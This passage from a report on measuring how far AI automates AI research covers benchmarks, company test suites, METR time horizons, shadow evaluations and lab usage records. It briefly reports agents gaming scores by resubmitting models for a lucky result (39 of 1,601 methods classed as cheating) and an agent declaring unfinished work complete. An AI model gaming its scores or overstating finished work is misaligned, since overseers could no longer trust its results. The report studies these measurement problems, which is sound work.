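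Results varied widely around the average of 0.79. The agent beat the developer at function calling, where a program can check the answer, and did badly on open-ended requests, where good answers vary and someone has to judge them. The agent had the advantage of training for one named test at a time, while the developer released a single model that has to handle every task. But the developer also had an advantage, because it was not limited to ten hours on one chip, as the agent was.

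The score depends on the agent's setup as well as the model. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* lists several projects that raised PostTrainBench scores by adding structure around the agent, such as a shared pool of datasets or separate steps for planning, training and logging. A laboratory that tests a model with a simple setup may therefore underestimate what its own engineers could achieve with it.

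### The companies' own tests

Companies can write tasks that resemble their own work more closely and keep them secret so the answers stay out of training data. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 on a suite of six tasks in May 2025, and its system card for Opus 4.5 lists the same six. They cover kernels, time-series forecasting, training a language model, a new compiler, and two reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) problems, one with text and one with a four-legged robot. Anthropic also used a second suite and a staff survey.

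The score in the kernels task is how many times faster the model makes the code. Claude Mythos Preview's 52-fold speed-up appears to be from the language-model task. Rhodes, in *Anthropic Mythos Preview internal data*, gives an average of about 3x for Claude Opus 4, so in under a year Anthropic's models went from slightly below the skilled person's 4x to 13 times that figure.

OpenAI has a similar task, NanoGPT, but reports the results on a different scale. The agent gets one H100 and has to train a small language model to a set quality as fast as possible. Its score is the share of the starting code's training time that it saves. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the best human solution scores 72.38%, so it runs about 3.6 times as fast as the starting code.

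The results look quite different depending on the scale. The next table shows Anthropic's three figures on OpenAI's scale and on a logarithmic scale where the skilled person's result is 1.

| Result on Anthropic's task | Speed-up | Share of time saved | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 3x | 67% | 0.79 |
| Skilled person, 4 to 8 hours | 4x | 75% | 1.00 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 52x | 98% | 2.85 |

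A press officer could describe Mythos Preview as 13 times better than the expert or as 23 percentage points better, and both would be accurate. OpenAI's scale leaves almost no room above 98%, so further large gains in speed would barely show. (The two companies' tasks differ, so the table says nothing about whose models are better.)

OpenAI used to rely on two other internal tests. In Monorepo-Bench, models had to reproduce changes that OpenAI's engineers had made to the company's code. OPQA consisted of problems that had held up the company's own research. OpenAI replaced both when it launched GPT-5.6 Sol, because Monorepo-Bench scores were getting too close to the maximum and a review found that some OPQA problems were impossible to solve under the test's conditions. The second fault is easy to miss because if a fifth of the problems can't be solved, a perfect model scores 80%, and outsiders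 may think it can still improve.

The replacement suite has five parts, including NanoGPT. In another, KernelGen 1P, agents write kernels for OpenAI's own hardware, and OpenAI describes Astra's performance as strong. A third is a reduced version of PostTrainBench, with five hours instead of ten and four target tests instead of seven. A program can check the answers in all four. OpenAI left out ArenaHard, which uses open-ended requests and on which GPT-5.6 Sol did very badly.

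The fourth part is MLE-Bench Revised, which has 72 problems. OpenAI kept the most informative of the old competitions and replaced others with new ones from 2025 and 2026. It now uses extra computing power to generate many good solutions to each problem, then ranks the agent's solution among them instead of comparing it with those of people on Kaggle.

OpenAI's most realistic test, the Internal Research Debugging Evaluation, consists of 41 real bugs from the company's experiments, each of which took experienced researchers hours or days to fix. GPT-6 Astra scored 78.05% (32 of 41), which was better than GPT-5.6 Sol but below the threshold that OpenAI treats as an indication of High capability in AI self-improvement. If the 41 bugs were a random sample of the company's bugs, the margin of error would be about 13 percentage points either way, so a score just below that threshold would be weak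 evidence that a model lacks the capability.

### Saturation

Companies mostly use these tests to rule out a dangerous ability. They set in advance a score that any model with the ability should reach. If a model falls short after a serious attempt to get its best performance, the company concludes that it lacks the ability. A model that reaches the score may still lack it, because the tasks cover only part of a researcher's job.

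An example with invented numbers shows how such a test stops working. Suppose a company thinks there is a 10% chance that its new model could do an entry-level researcher's job. A model that could do the job would pass the tests 95% of the time, and one that couldn't would pass 20% of the time. The new model fails, so the chance that it could do the job drops below 1%. Two years later, models have become so good at short tasks that even those that couldn't do the job pass 90% of the time. The company again starts from a 10% chance, but this time its model passes, and the chance rises only to 10.5%.

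By November 2025, all the AI research tests in Anthropic's suite were close to saturation, according to the company's system card for Claude Opus 4.5. For Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Anthropic based its conclusion mainly on a survey of 16 employees, as METR noted in its review of that month's risk report. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview followed in April. *Section 2*, an online summary of the safety tests in that card, reports that the model beat the best human performance on every task in the suite.

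Scores kept rising overall. The best speed-up on the kernels task was 252x for Opus 4.5, 190x for Opus 4.6 and 399x for Mythos Preview. The test can still separate a stronger model from a weaker one, though the dip for Opus 4.6 suggests that the best of several attempts is a noisy measure. But once every new model scores far above the human level, the test cannot rule out that a model could replace a researcher.

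Anthropic still concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold, but it needed other arguments. It accepted that the model's abilities had improved faster than the earlier trend, and attributed this to advances by human researchers. It also judged that the model could not yet replace its research scientists and engineers, especially the senior ones. Anthropic said it was less confident of this conclusion than for any previous model.

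The company's autumn system cards follow the same pattern. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, puts the model well below the company's human researchers and describes its effect on the pace of research as in line with current trends. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 described that model as far from substituting for research staff and added that internal measures did not show a sustained doubling of the pace due to AI. In both cases Anthropic reported that outside testing was consistent with its conclusion. These judgements cover the whole of a researcher's job and the pace of research across the company, so scores on the six tasks could not confirm or refute them.

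In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz complains that in all the risk categories the company now gathers data, sees the numbers go up and then decides by feel. He thinks most of the decisions are good, but in the biology section he wants to know what higher number would have changed the decision. With rule-out scores this was clear, because the company set them before it tested the model. Replacing them with an overall judgement gives a more relevant answer, but makes it much harder for outsiders to tell whether the standard has changed.

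One remedy is to write harder tasks, but human baselines for long tasks are expensive. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that the tasks behind its original estimates of time horizon (the length of task that a model can complete) mostly took people eight hours or less, so METR has to build longer ones. Kwa and colleagues used 2,529 hours of human attempts for their set of about 170 tasks. If a working month is 167 hours, the same number of hours would cover only about 15 attempts at month-long tasks. It would be hard to get several experts to try each task, and models might improve considerably while the experts were still working.

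Anthropic has found a cheaper way to get long tasks, which is to use research that people have done but not published. In comments quoted by Mowshowitz, METR says Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.2 solves a clear majority of an internal set of such problems, each representing about a month of academic work. The model also nearly saturated another long task, of which its predecessors had solved between half and three quarters. Even the harder replacement tasks may therefore soon be saturated.

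### How far a score carries over to real research

Most research-task benchmarks favour AI in similar ways. Each task has a clear goal, because a program has to score it. Kwa and colleagues point out that this makes tasks less open-ended and reduces the need for sensible value judgements. Their tasks also rarely punish a single mistake, involve no other agents, and take place in surroundings that only the participant changes. By contrast, the researcher with the data filter competes with colleagues for computers, and if she misreads a result she may waste weeks of machine time.

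Fast feedback helps agents even more. An agent speeding up a kernel can find out within seconds or minutes whether a change worked, and it can try hundreds of changes without tiring. This probably explains much of the 52-fold speed-up. The advantage shrinks when each trial takes two weeks, because the agent then gets no more trials than a person and has to choose them well.

The third difference is size. NanoGPT and PostTrainBench each use a single graphics chip, while a leading company trains its main models on many thousands. OpenAI acknowledges that its NanoGPT test does not show that a model can "design, derisk, and operate" training runs at the largest scale. Some improvements that work in a small model disappear in a large one, and predicting which is one of the hardest parts of the job. One RE-Bench task does involve predicting from small runs to a larger one, because the participant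 has to work out the best size for a language model using only training runs that use less than a fiftieth of its computing power. But the final model is still tiny, and the scorer can train it to check the answer.

The human baseline may also be lower than it looks, because the people who take these tests are skilled but have never seen the code. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as METR's own staff on a small set of ordinary fixes to METR's software. The AI agents' results matched what one would expect from the contractors' times, not the staff's. If the same ratio held for research tasks, which nobody has shown, work that takes a newcomer eight hours would take an insider about half an hour to an hour and a half, and a model that matches the newcomer would save a company's own researcher only that much time.

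Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as novelty, limited resources and changing surroundings. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidy ones of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on both. Benchmarks may therefore overstate what models can do in a real laboratory today but still give a fair idea of how fast they are improving. Even the messier tasks were much tidier than work in a real laboratory, though, so the finding may not hold there.

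Some benchmark tasks are also real work. A company that gets a faster kernel for its own chips can use it the same day, and the bugs in OpenAI's benchmark had delayed experiments. High scores on such tasks are good evidence that AI can take over part of the "build" phase and some of the troubleshooting in "run" and "analyse". They are much weaker evidence that AI can choose which experiments should get computing time, since none of the tests described here measures that.

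The instructions in a test like OpenAI's debugging test can also give an agent information that a researcher wouldn't have. An agent told to find a bug already knows there is one, whereas a researcher with a disappointing result has to work out whether the code or the idea is wrong. OpenAI included six tasks that remove some of this help. In these, the model isn't told what to look for, and has to rediscover misbehaviour by AI models, or faulty training environments, that the company's researchers had found in real experiments.

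## Time horizons and open-ended research projects

Most research-task benchmarks have their own scale, so a company that replaces a saturated test with a harder one can't compare the new scores with the old. METR's time horizon avoids this by measuring the difficulty of every task by how long it takes a skilled person to complete. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%.

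### How METR calculates a time horizon

Kwa and colleagues introduced the method in 2025. It has four steps:

1. Skilled people attempt each task against the clock. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, the length is two hours.
2. An AI agent attempts each task several times, and METR marks every attempt as a success or a failure.
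3. METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve between 0% and 100%, to the agent's success rate against the logarithm of the human time.
4. METR finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%.

The shortest tasks, such as picking out the shell script from a list of four files, take a person a few seconds. One of the longer ones takes eight hours and involves rewriting a program that tests trading strategies, with the aim of making it run 30 times as fast.

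The equation of the curve is

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon and β is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. METR (2026) rearranges it to give the horizon at any success rate:

horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

At a 50% success rate, the bracket equals 1 and the horizon is h. At 80%, the bracket equals 1/4 and the horizon depends heavily on β. The table shows the success rates of two invented models, each with a 50% horizon of four hours.

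| Human time | Model A (β = 0.8) | Model B (β = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 90% | 98% |
| 42 minutes | 80% | 93% |
| 95 minutes | 68% | 80% |
| 4 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 25% | 11% |

Model A's 80% horizon is 4 hours × (1/4)^1.25, or 42 minutes, and Model B's is 95 minutes. Model B is more dependable on short tasks, but someone who can recognise a good answer might prefer Model A for a 16-hour task, because it succeeds more than twice as often as Model B at that length.

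Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, but the gap can be larger. METR's first measurement of Claude Opus 4.5 gave a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, the longest at the time, and an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. The 80% horizon was about the same as for older models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

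### Recent values and the limits of the task suite

In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and recalculated the horizons of 14 models, including these five.

| Model | 50% horizon in minutes | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 3.6 | 1.6 to 7.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 | 32 to 106 |
| o3 | 121 | 74 to 201 |
| GPT-5 | 214 | 117 to 480 |
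| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 | 170 to 729 |

In March, METR corrected an error in its curve fitting, so its current values differ from these. Newer models have much longer horizons. Anthropic cites 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and METR's estimate of "at least" 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. METR said the three values it gave for GPT-5.6 Sol in June were not robust.

The estimate for Mythos Preview has no upper limit because the suite has too few long tasks. To find the length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR has measured human times for just five of those and estimated the rest. In February, METR described even the expanded suite as nearly saturated. Since May, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR publishes new values, has carried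 a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

METR published an update on 20 November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present results for public models and describe these capabilities in the title as "getting harder to measure". The update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding.

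The estimated growth rate of time horizons depends on the starting year. Kwa and colleagues estimated that horizons doubled every 207 days from 2019 to early 2025. With the expanded suite, METR estimated a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. At these rates, horizons would grow about 3.6-fold, 7-fold and 17-fold per year, respectively. Anthropic uses a doubling time of roughly four months, which is about 8-fold growth per year.

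The measured doubling time also depends on the choice of tasks. For the period since 2023, it was 165 days on the old suite and 131 days on the new one, although the models were mostly the same. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

METR also treats the human times as exact, although some rest on a few attempts or on a guess. The pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for this uncertainty in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons were less stable; for example, accounting for people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which could also change the doubling time.

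In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. A model can therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with much less improvement than it needs to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The leading models crossed this range between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so some of the fast growth in that period may come from the unit of measurement. The 89-day estimate covers part of that period.

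### What a time horizon leaves out

A time horizon describes the tasks a model can complete by how long they take people, not by how long the model can work alone. In a note published by METR (2026), one of the method's main authors lists confusing the two among the common misinterpretations of the work. Anthropic encourages this confusion when it writes that Mythos Preview "could work for" at least 16 hours. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent might finish a 16-hour task in a few hours. An agent can also run for days on easy work, but METR would count 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times.

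Even at a model's 50% horizon, its chance of success can vary widely between tasks of the same length. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose measured horizon was then 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. A researcher who knows which kinds of task the model can do will get much more out of it than they would expect from a 50% success rate.

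The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other areas, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs. It found similar exponential trends but very different horizons, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that even in computing, records of real work at OpenAI and Google show far shorter horizons than METR's chart.

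A time horizon also doesn't measure how much a model speeds up research. Suppose a researcher works at the same speed as METR's test-takers and gives a model with a four-hour horizon ten tasks that would each take her four hours. Five of the results are correct. If she needs an hour to check each result and then does the failed tasks herself, she spends 30 hours instead of 40, an uplift of 1.33x. If checking takes two hours per result, she saves no time. Two laboratories could therefore get quite different benefits from the same model.

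### Research questions without a known answer

A program can score nearly all the tasks described so far. Open-ended research requires choosing a hypothesis, deciding what evidence would settle it and noticing when an approach has failed. Some developers have tested AI on such work by submitting AI-written papers to conferences, but peer review is a noisy measure. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, has twice had two committees review the same papers, and the results suggest that a second committee would reject about half the papers the first accepted. A developer can also submit many papers and report only the acceptances.

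In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tried what they call a shadow evaluation. They gave an agent the central question of an unpublished paper, and the paper's authors then graded the agent's work as if reviewing it for a conference. The agent could not look up the answer, and the graders had spent months on the same question.

The team used two papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2026, one on controlling the personas that language models adopt and the other on detecting distribution shift in the data given to a tabular model. For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model usage, GPUs for experiments and full web access.

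The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Most of the coauthors surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck in a loop of errors. But the graders rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They found the choice of data and experiments poorly justified and the writing very hard to follow. When the team repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software, most of the same weaknesses appeared.

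Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the work, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. But the team helped the agents by fixing a software bug, extending the deadline by a day and asking for a clearer rewrite. The result applies only to models from mid-2026. The team could not test Anthropic's strongest model then, because the company had deliberately limited that model's abilities in frontier AI research.

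### Choosing what to try

Both sets of graders thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and resembled their own early ideas. The agents did worse once those hypotheses failed. David Africa, who graded the persona paper, observed that the agent's ideas became narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one.

Anthropic has compared Claude models with its own researchers at choosing the next step in a research project. It took 129 moments from real sessions in early 2026 in which a researcher, working with Claude on an open-ended problem, had gone in an unhelpful direction. It showed various Claude models the work up to that point and asked them to propose the next step. Another Claude, which was also shown how the session ended, judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better. It judged Claude Opus 4.5's step better 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64%.

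The margin of error on each figure is about 8 or 9 percentage points, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain. The bigger limitation is that Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly. On a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If all decisions were of these two kinds, more than two-thirds would have to be weak ones for Mythos Preview to beat the researcher over half the time. Anthropic presents the test as a way to compare models over time and calls the result an early signal.

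*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), which came partly out of Anthropic, compared agents' ideas with those of 28 people. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train small models out of ten kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief). Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a method, train a model with it for about 30 minutes on one graphics chip, and receive a score based on three to five tests.

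The tests used a normalised scale like RE-Bench's, with the untrained model at 0% and a perfect result at 100%. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the scores, which is zero if any score is zero. Chen and colleagues also disqualified methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

The 28 researchers averaged 2.5 years' experience in AI safety and had up to eight hours to develop an idea. They produced 30 ideas covering seven of the ten problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

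The contest was unequal, and Chen and colleagues do not treat it as a direct comparison. The human ideas were not revised, while the agents tried about 150 methods per problem and learned from the scores. Picking the best of many noisy results also inflates the winning score. If 150 methods were equally good and random error typically moved each score by 2 points, the top one would look about 5 points better than it was. On three of the seven problems, no human idea both preserved the model's general abilities and scored above zero.

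In an earlier project, published in April 2026, Anthropic let people revise their work as they studied how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two researchers recovered roughly 23% of the performance lost through weak supervision, while a group of agents recovered 97% in 800 hours of combined work. The agents' result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

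Chen and colleagues also tested whether agents need a person to suggest a research direction. They started 30 runs from a researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30, and the two groups did about equally well. However, all the agents had read the same survey of published methods, and those given a human idea were free to abandon it. The experiment suggests that agents can work out how to reach a goal that someone has already defined and made measurable, but it did not test whether they can choose the goal themselves.

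### Judging a result and knowing when to stop

Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 beat experienced researchers in Chen and colleagues' study but failed badly in the shadow evaluations. The model alone does not explain this difference. A more likely reason is that Chen and colleagues' agents got a reliable score after every attempt, while those in the shadow evaluations had to judge their own results.

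The agents did this poorly. The one working on tabular data tried several signals from inside the model, found that none worked and concluded that no such signal existed. Viet Nguyen, its grader, called this "a huge leap". The agents could ask AI reviewers for criticism, and these reviewers spotted many of the same faults as the human graders. The agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, because they gave fatal objections about as much weight as minor ones.

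The two agents also stopped at the wrong times. The agent on the persona project planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other considered and rejected six approaches within 14 hours. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent, and one declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, just after its own reviewer had rejected the work again. GPT-5.6 Sol made the opposite mistake, spending all $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, with only a few hundred dollars of it left for the paper.

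Chen and colleagues made many of these decisions for their agents. A run ended after 48 hours or when the scores levelled off. Agents had to describe each method before they saw its score, and a hidden test checked whether the gains held up elsewhere. Even so, the team classed 39 of the 1,601 methods as cheating. In 26 of these, an agent had resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance.

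Such checks work only if people know what a good result looks like. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) warn in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that automated safety research could look convincing but contain critical errors that neither people nor agents notice, making a company confident in an unsafe model. Models also do badly at designing good tests. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations for its November update, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

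Researchers disagree about how much these weaknesses hold back AI development. Anthropic argues that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which models already do well. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much work at the leading laboratories depends on open-ended research. But even work with a clear score can be slow. Chen and colleagues point out that some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, so automated researchers would lose the advantage of fast feedback.

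## Records of work inside the laboratories

The tests described so far use tasks chosen for testing. Companies also have records of the work their researchers give to AI, such as code change histories and logs of agents' sessions. These records cover the untidy work that benchmarks leave out, and nobody has to design a task or hire experts to set a baseline. But staff, tools, computing power and tasks all change from month to month, so a rise in a measure based on these records may have several causes.

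### Code and experiments

In May 2026, Anthropic's records attributed to Claude more than 80% of the lines of code that the company merged, or accepted into its production code. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic launched its coding agent, Claude Code. The company's leaders have publicly given figures of 90% or more, which include scripts and experimental code. Anthropic considers the lower figure cautious because its records miss some of Claude's lines and because people didn't write all of the remaining lines by hand.

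The reported share of code written by AI therefore depends on what a company counts. In January 2026, Fortune (2026) reported an Anthropic spokesperson's estimate that AI wrote 70% to 90% of the company's code, while Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, said that AI wrote all of his. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. Microsoft's chief executive put his company's share at about 30% in April 2025. Because these figures differ in date and in what they count, they can't be used to rank the companies today.

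AI's share of the code can also rise with no gain in research. Suppose an engineer used to type a 100-line program herself. She now explains it to an agent in such detail that the explanation takes just as long, and the agent writes 200 lines that do the same thing. The AI share has gone from 0 to 100% and the amount of code has doubled, but she has saved no time. And once the share is above 80%, it has little room to rise further, even if AI's contribution improves a lot.

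The number of lines of code per engineer has no such ceiling. At Anthropic it was steady from 2021 to 2024, began to climb in 2025 when Claude became able to run code as well as suggest it, and climbed faster in 2026, reaching eight times the 2024 level by the second quarter. OpenAI's code per active contributor has also risen several-fold since before 2025, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents For More Work*. Anthropic says it doesn't reward staff for lines of code, so they have no obvious reason to pad their code. Agents may still write longer programs than people would.

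When code is easier to produce, people also take on jobs they would once have skipped. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's service by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. The fixes presumably helped customers, but they would add to the count of code even if they did nothing for the next model. Anthropic would hardly have assigned someone to the job for four years, so it did not save that much of anyone's time.

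Anthropic says that human review of the extra code has become a bottleneck, and it now has Claude check every proposed change for defects. The company tested this on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its chatbot's website.

OpenAI counts experiments as well as code. In August 2026 the number per active experimenter was the highest since tracking began in January 2025. OpenAI notes that this coincided with wider use of Codex, its coding agent, but also that it had much more computing power than in 2025. With more machines, researchers could have run more experiments without any help from AI. They may also be running smaller or less carefully chosen experiments. A researcher who runs thirty with an agent might learn no more than one who thinks for a day and sets up three by hand. OpenAI was also restricting work on its strongest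 model that month, so a high count doesn't necessarily mean that more work went into the next release.

### Spending and running time

OpenAI calculates the value of its researchers' agent use at API prices, the list prices that outside customers pay to use its models in their own software. The table shows daily use for the median researcher and the researcher at the 90th percentile. The September figures are from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

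| 2026 | Median researcher | 90th percentile | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-August | over $600 | over $7,000 | about 12 |
| September | $1,500 | $11,000 | about 7 |
| October | $2,400 | $23,000 | about 10 |

The median was $162 in July, according to Finance.ua's *OpenAI раскрыла, сколько ее исследователи тратят на ИИ-агентов для программирования*, and had grown roughly fifteenfold by October. OpenAI's November report concludes that the heaviest users are pulling further ahead. They did so between September and October, but the gap relative to the median was at least as wide in mid-August.

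Dollar figures mix the quantity of AI used with its price. A researcher who switches to a model that costs twice as much per token doubles her recorded spending even if she uses the same number of tokens. OpenAI's own cost of running the models may also be much lower than the list price, but The Rundown AI points out that the company doesn't disclose it.

People may also use agents more than their work requires. ITPro's *OpenAI says some researchers are blowing through $7,000 in AI tokens* describes "tokenmaxxing", the practice of using as many tokens as possible. Uber encouraged and rewarded it, then had to cap employees' spending after using up its annual AI budget in four months. OpenAI's researchers may have no such incentive, but they also don't pay for their tokens.

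OpenAI's most widely repeated figure compares its agents' running time with the workdays of its research staff. The company divides the total hours its agents run by eight to get "agent-workdays". The ratio of agent-workdays to staff workdays was below 1 until June and had risen to 3.1 by mid-August. An agent that runs continuously counts as three agent-workdays every 24 hours, so the ratio would be about 3 if each researcher at work kept one agent running all the time.

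Running time is a poor measure of work because it can go up when agents get worse. An agent that fixes a bug in one hour adds an eighth of a workday, while one that tries for eight hours and fails adds a whole workday. The ratio can also understate the agents' output, since they are usually faster than people at the tasks they can do. It therefore doesn't show that each researcher has gained the equivalent of three more, although Jungco (2026) remarks in *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* that it may sound that way.

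Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per calendar day in October, eleven times as many as in May. The August figure of 3.1 is not directly comparable because it is per day of human work. If researchers work five days a week, 3.1 becomes about 2.2 per calendar day, which means that running time per researcher more than doubled between August and October.

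By October, two-thirds of the researchers had four or more agents running at once at their busiest moment of the day. OpenAI's September figures for this measure include subagents, which are agents that another agent starts to do part of its job. One request from a researcher can therefore count as several agents.

A drop in requests for help may be better evidence that agents are useful. OpenAI's researchers post technical questions in an internal channel staffed by other teams. The number of daily posts has more than halved since January, Finance.ua reports, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where the questions have gone instead. One team that used to hold sessions to help researchers with their experiments has stopped. Researchers who got bad answers from agents would presumably go back to asking their colleagues. But better documentation or more reliable machines could also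 have reduced the number of questions.

### How often agents succeed

Both OpenAI reports also estimate how often agents complete the tasks that researchers give them. Suppose the researcher with the data filter asks an agent to find out why a small training run keeps crashing. An AI judge, which OpenAI calls an agentic classifier, examines the session for evidence of the outcome, such as whether the run later finished. The judge also estimates how long the job would have taken a person. If the estimate is three hours, the session goes into the two-to-four-hour group. For its September charts, OpenAI left out sessions with uncertain outcomes and any data point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

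The November report has these estimates of how often agents succeeded on their own.

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Unlike METR, OpenAI doesn't time people on these tasks. If its judge overestimates how long people need, some one-hour jobs end up in the two-to-four-hour group and raise the success rate there. Leaving out uncertain cases could affect the success rate even more. If 35 of 100 sessions clearly succeed, 35 clearly fail and 30 are uncertain, the published rate is 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 35% to 65%. Open-ended research is probably more common among the uncertain cases, because its success is harder to judge.

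A judge may also overestimate how well a task went. According to TechRadar, OpenAI's researchers report that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take a lot of human effort to correct. A judge that looks only at the session will count the work as a success even if someone finds a mistake a week later. OpenAI's search for evidence of the real outcome should reduce this error, but for some tasks the evidence appears late or not at all.

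OpenAI warns that the tasks may have changed as well as the agents. Success rates vary widely by type of work. The next table combines rates from OpenAI's summary with others that TechRadar and *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) took from the November report.

| Kind of work | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
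| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving (running finished models) | 25% |

Suppose researchers delegate only two kinds of task to agents, which succeed at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of inference-code tasks throughout the year. If monitoring grows from 20% of the tasks in March to 60% in October, the overall success rate rises from 36% to 57%, even though the agents haven't improved at either kind. That gain is almost as large as the one OpenAI reported for two-to-four-hour tasks.

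The real mix of work did change. Technical help and monitoring, which have the two highest rates in the table, grew noticeably between January and August. The documented time that staff spent on safety and alignment rose by 77% from January to September, partly because existing researchers switched to that work, where they probably gave their agents different tasks. But OpenAI also found that researchers were delegating more demanding work over time, which would hide some of the agents' improvement. The company could separate the agents' improvement from the changes in their work by giving each month's agents the same set of old tasks, or by calculating what the October rate would have been with the March mix.

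A high rate for monitoring may also overstate an agent's ability, because most checks on a healthy training run find nothing wrong. If there is a fault in one check out of five, an agent that always reports "no problem" is right 80% of the time but catches no faults. A company needs to know what share of the faults an agent catches, because each one it misses can waste days of machine time.

The success rates also depend on how the company treats human help. In the six months before the September report, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had involved at least one intervention by a person. The November report instead highlights what agents do on their own, so it leaves out cases where a researcher spent five minutes correcting an agent and got a day's work from it. A simple count of interventions doesn't distinguish these cases from ones where the agent contributed little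 because the researcher had to find the bug herself and tell the agent about it.

Anthropic also measures success on real work, and its figures look much better. Claude Code's success rate on the most open-ended tasks staff gave it reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. A session counts as successful only if Claude clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. In one case, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude access to the machines and very little information. Claude found the setting responsible in about two hours, and Anthropic estimates the work would normally take two to three days.

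This doesn't mean Claude is better than OpenAI's agents. Anthropic sorts tasks by how open-ended they are rather than by how long they take, its staff do different work from OpenAI's, and its judge is another Claude model, which might accept Claude's mistakes. Anthropic also warns that changes in workload can shift the rates in the short term.

### Is the horizon on real work growing?

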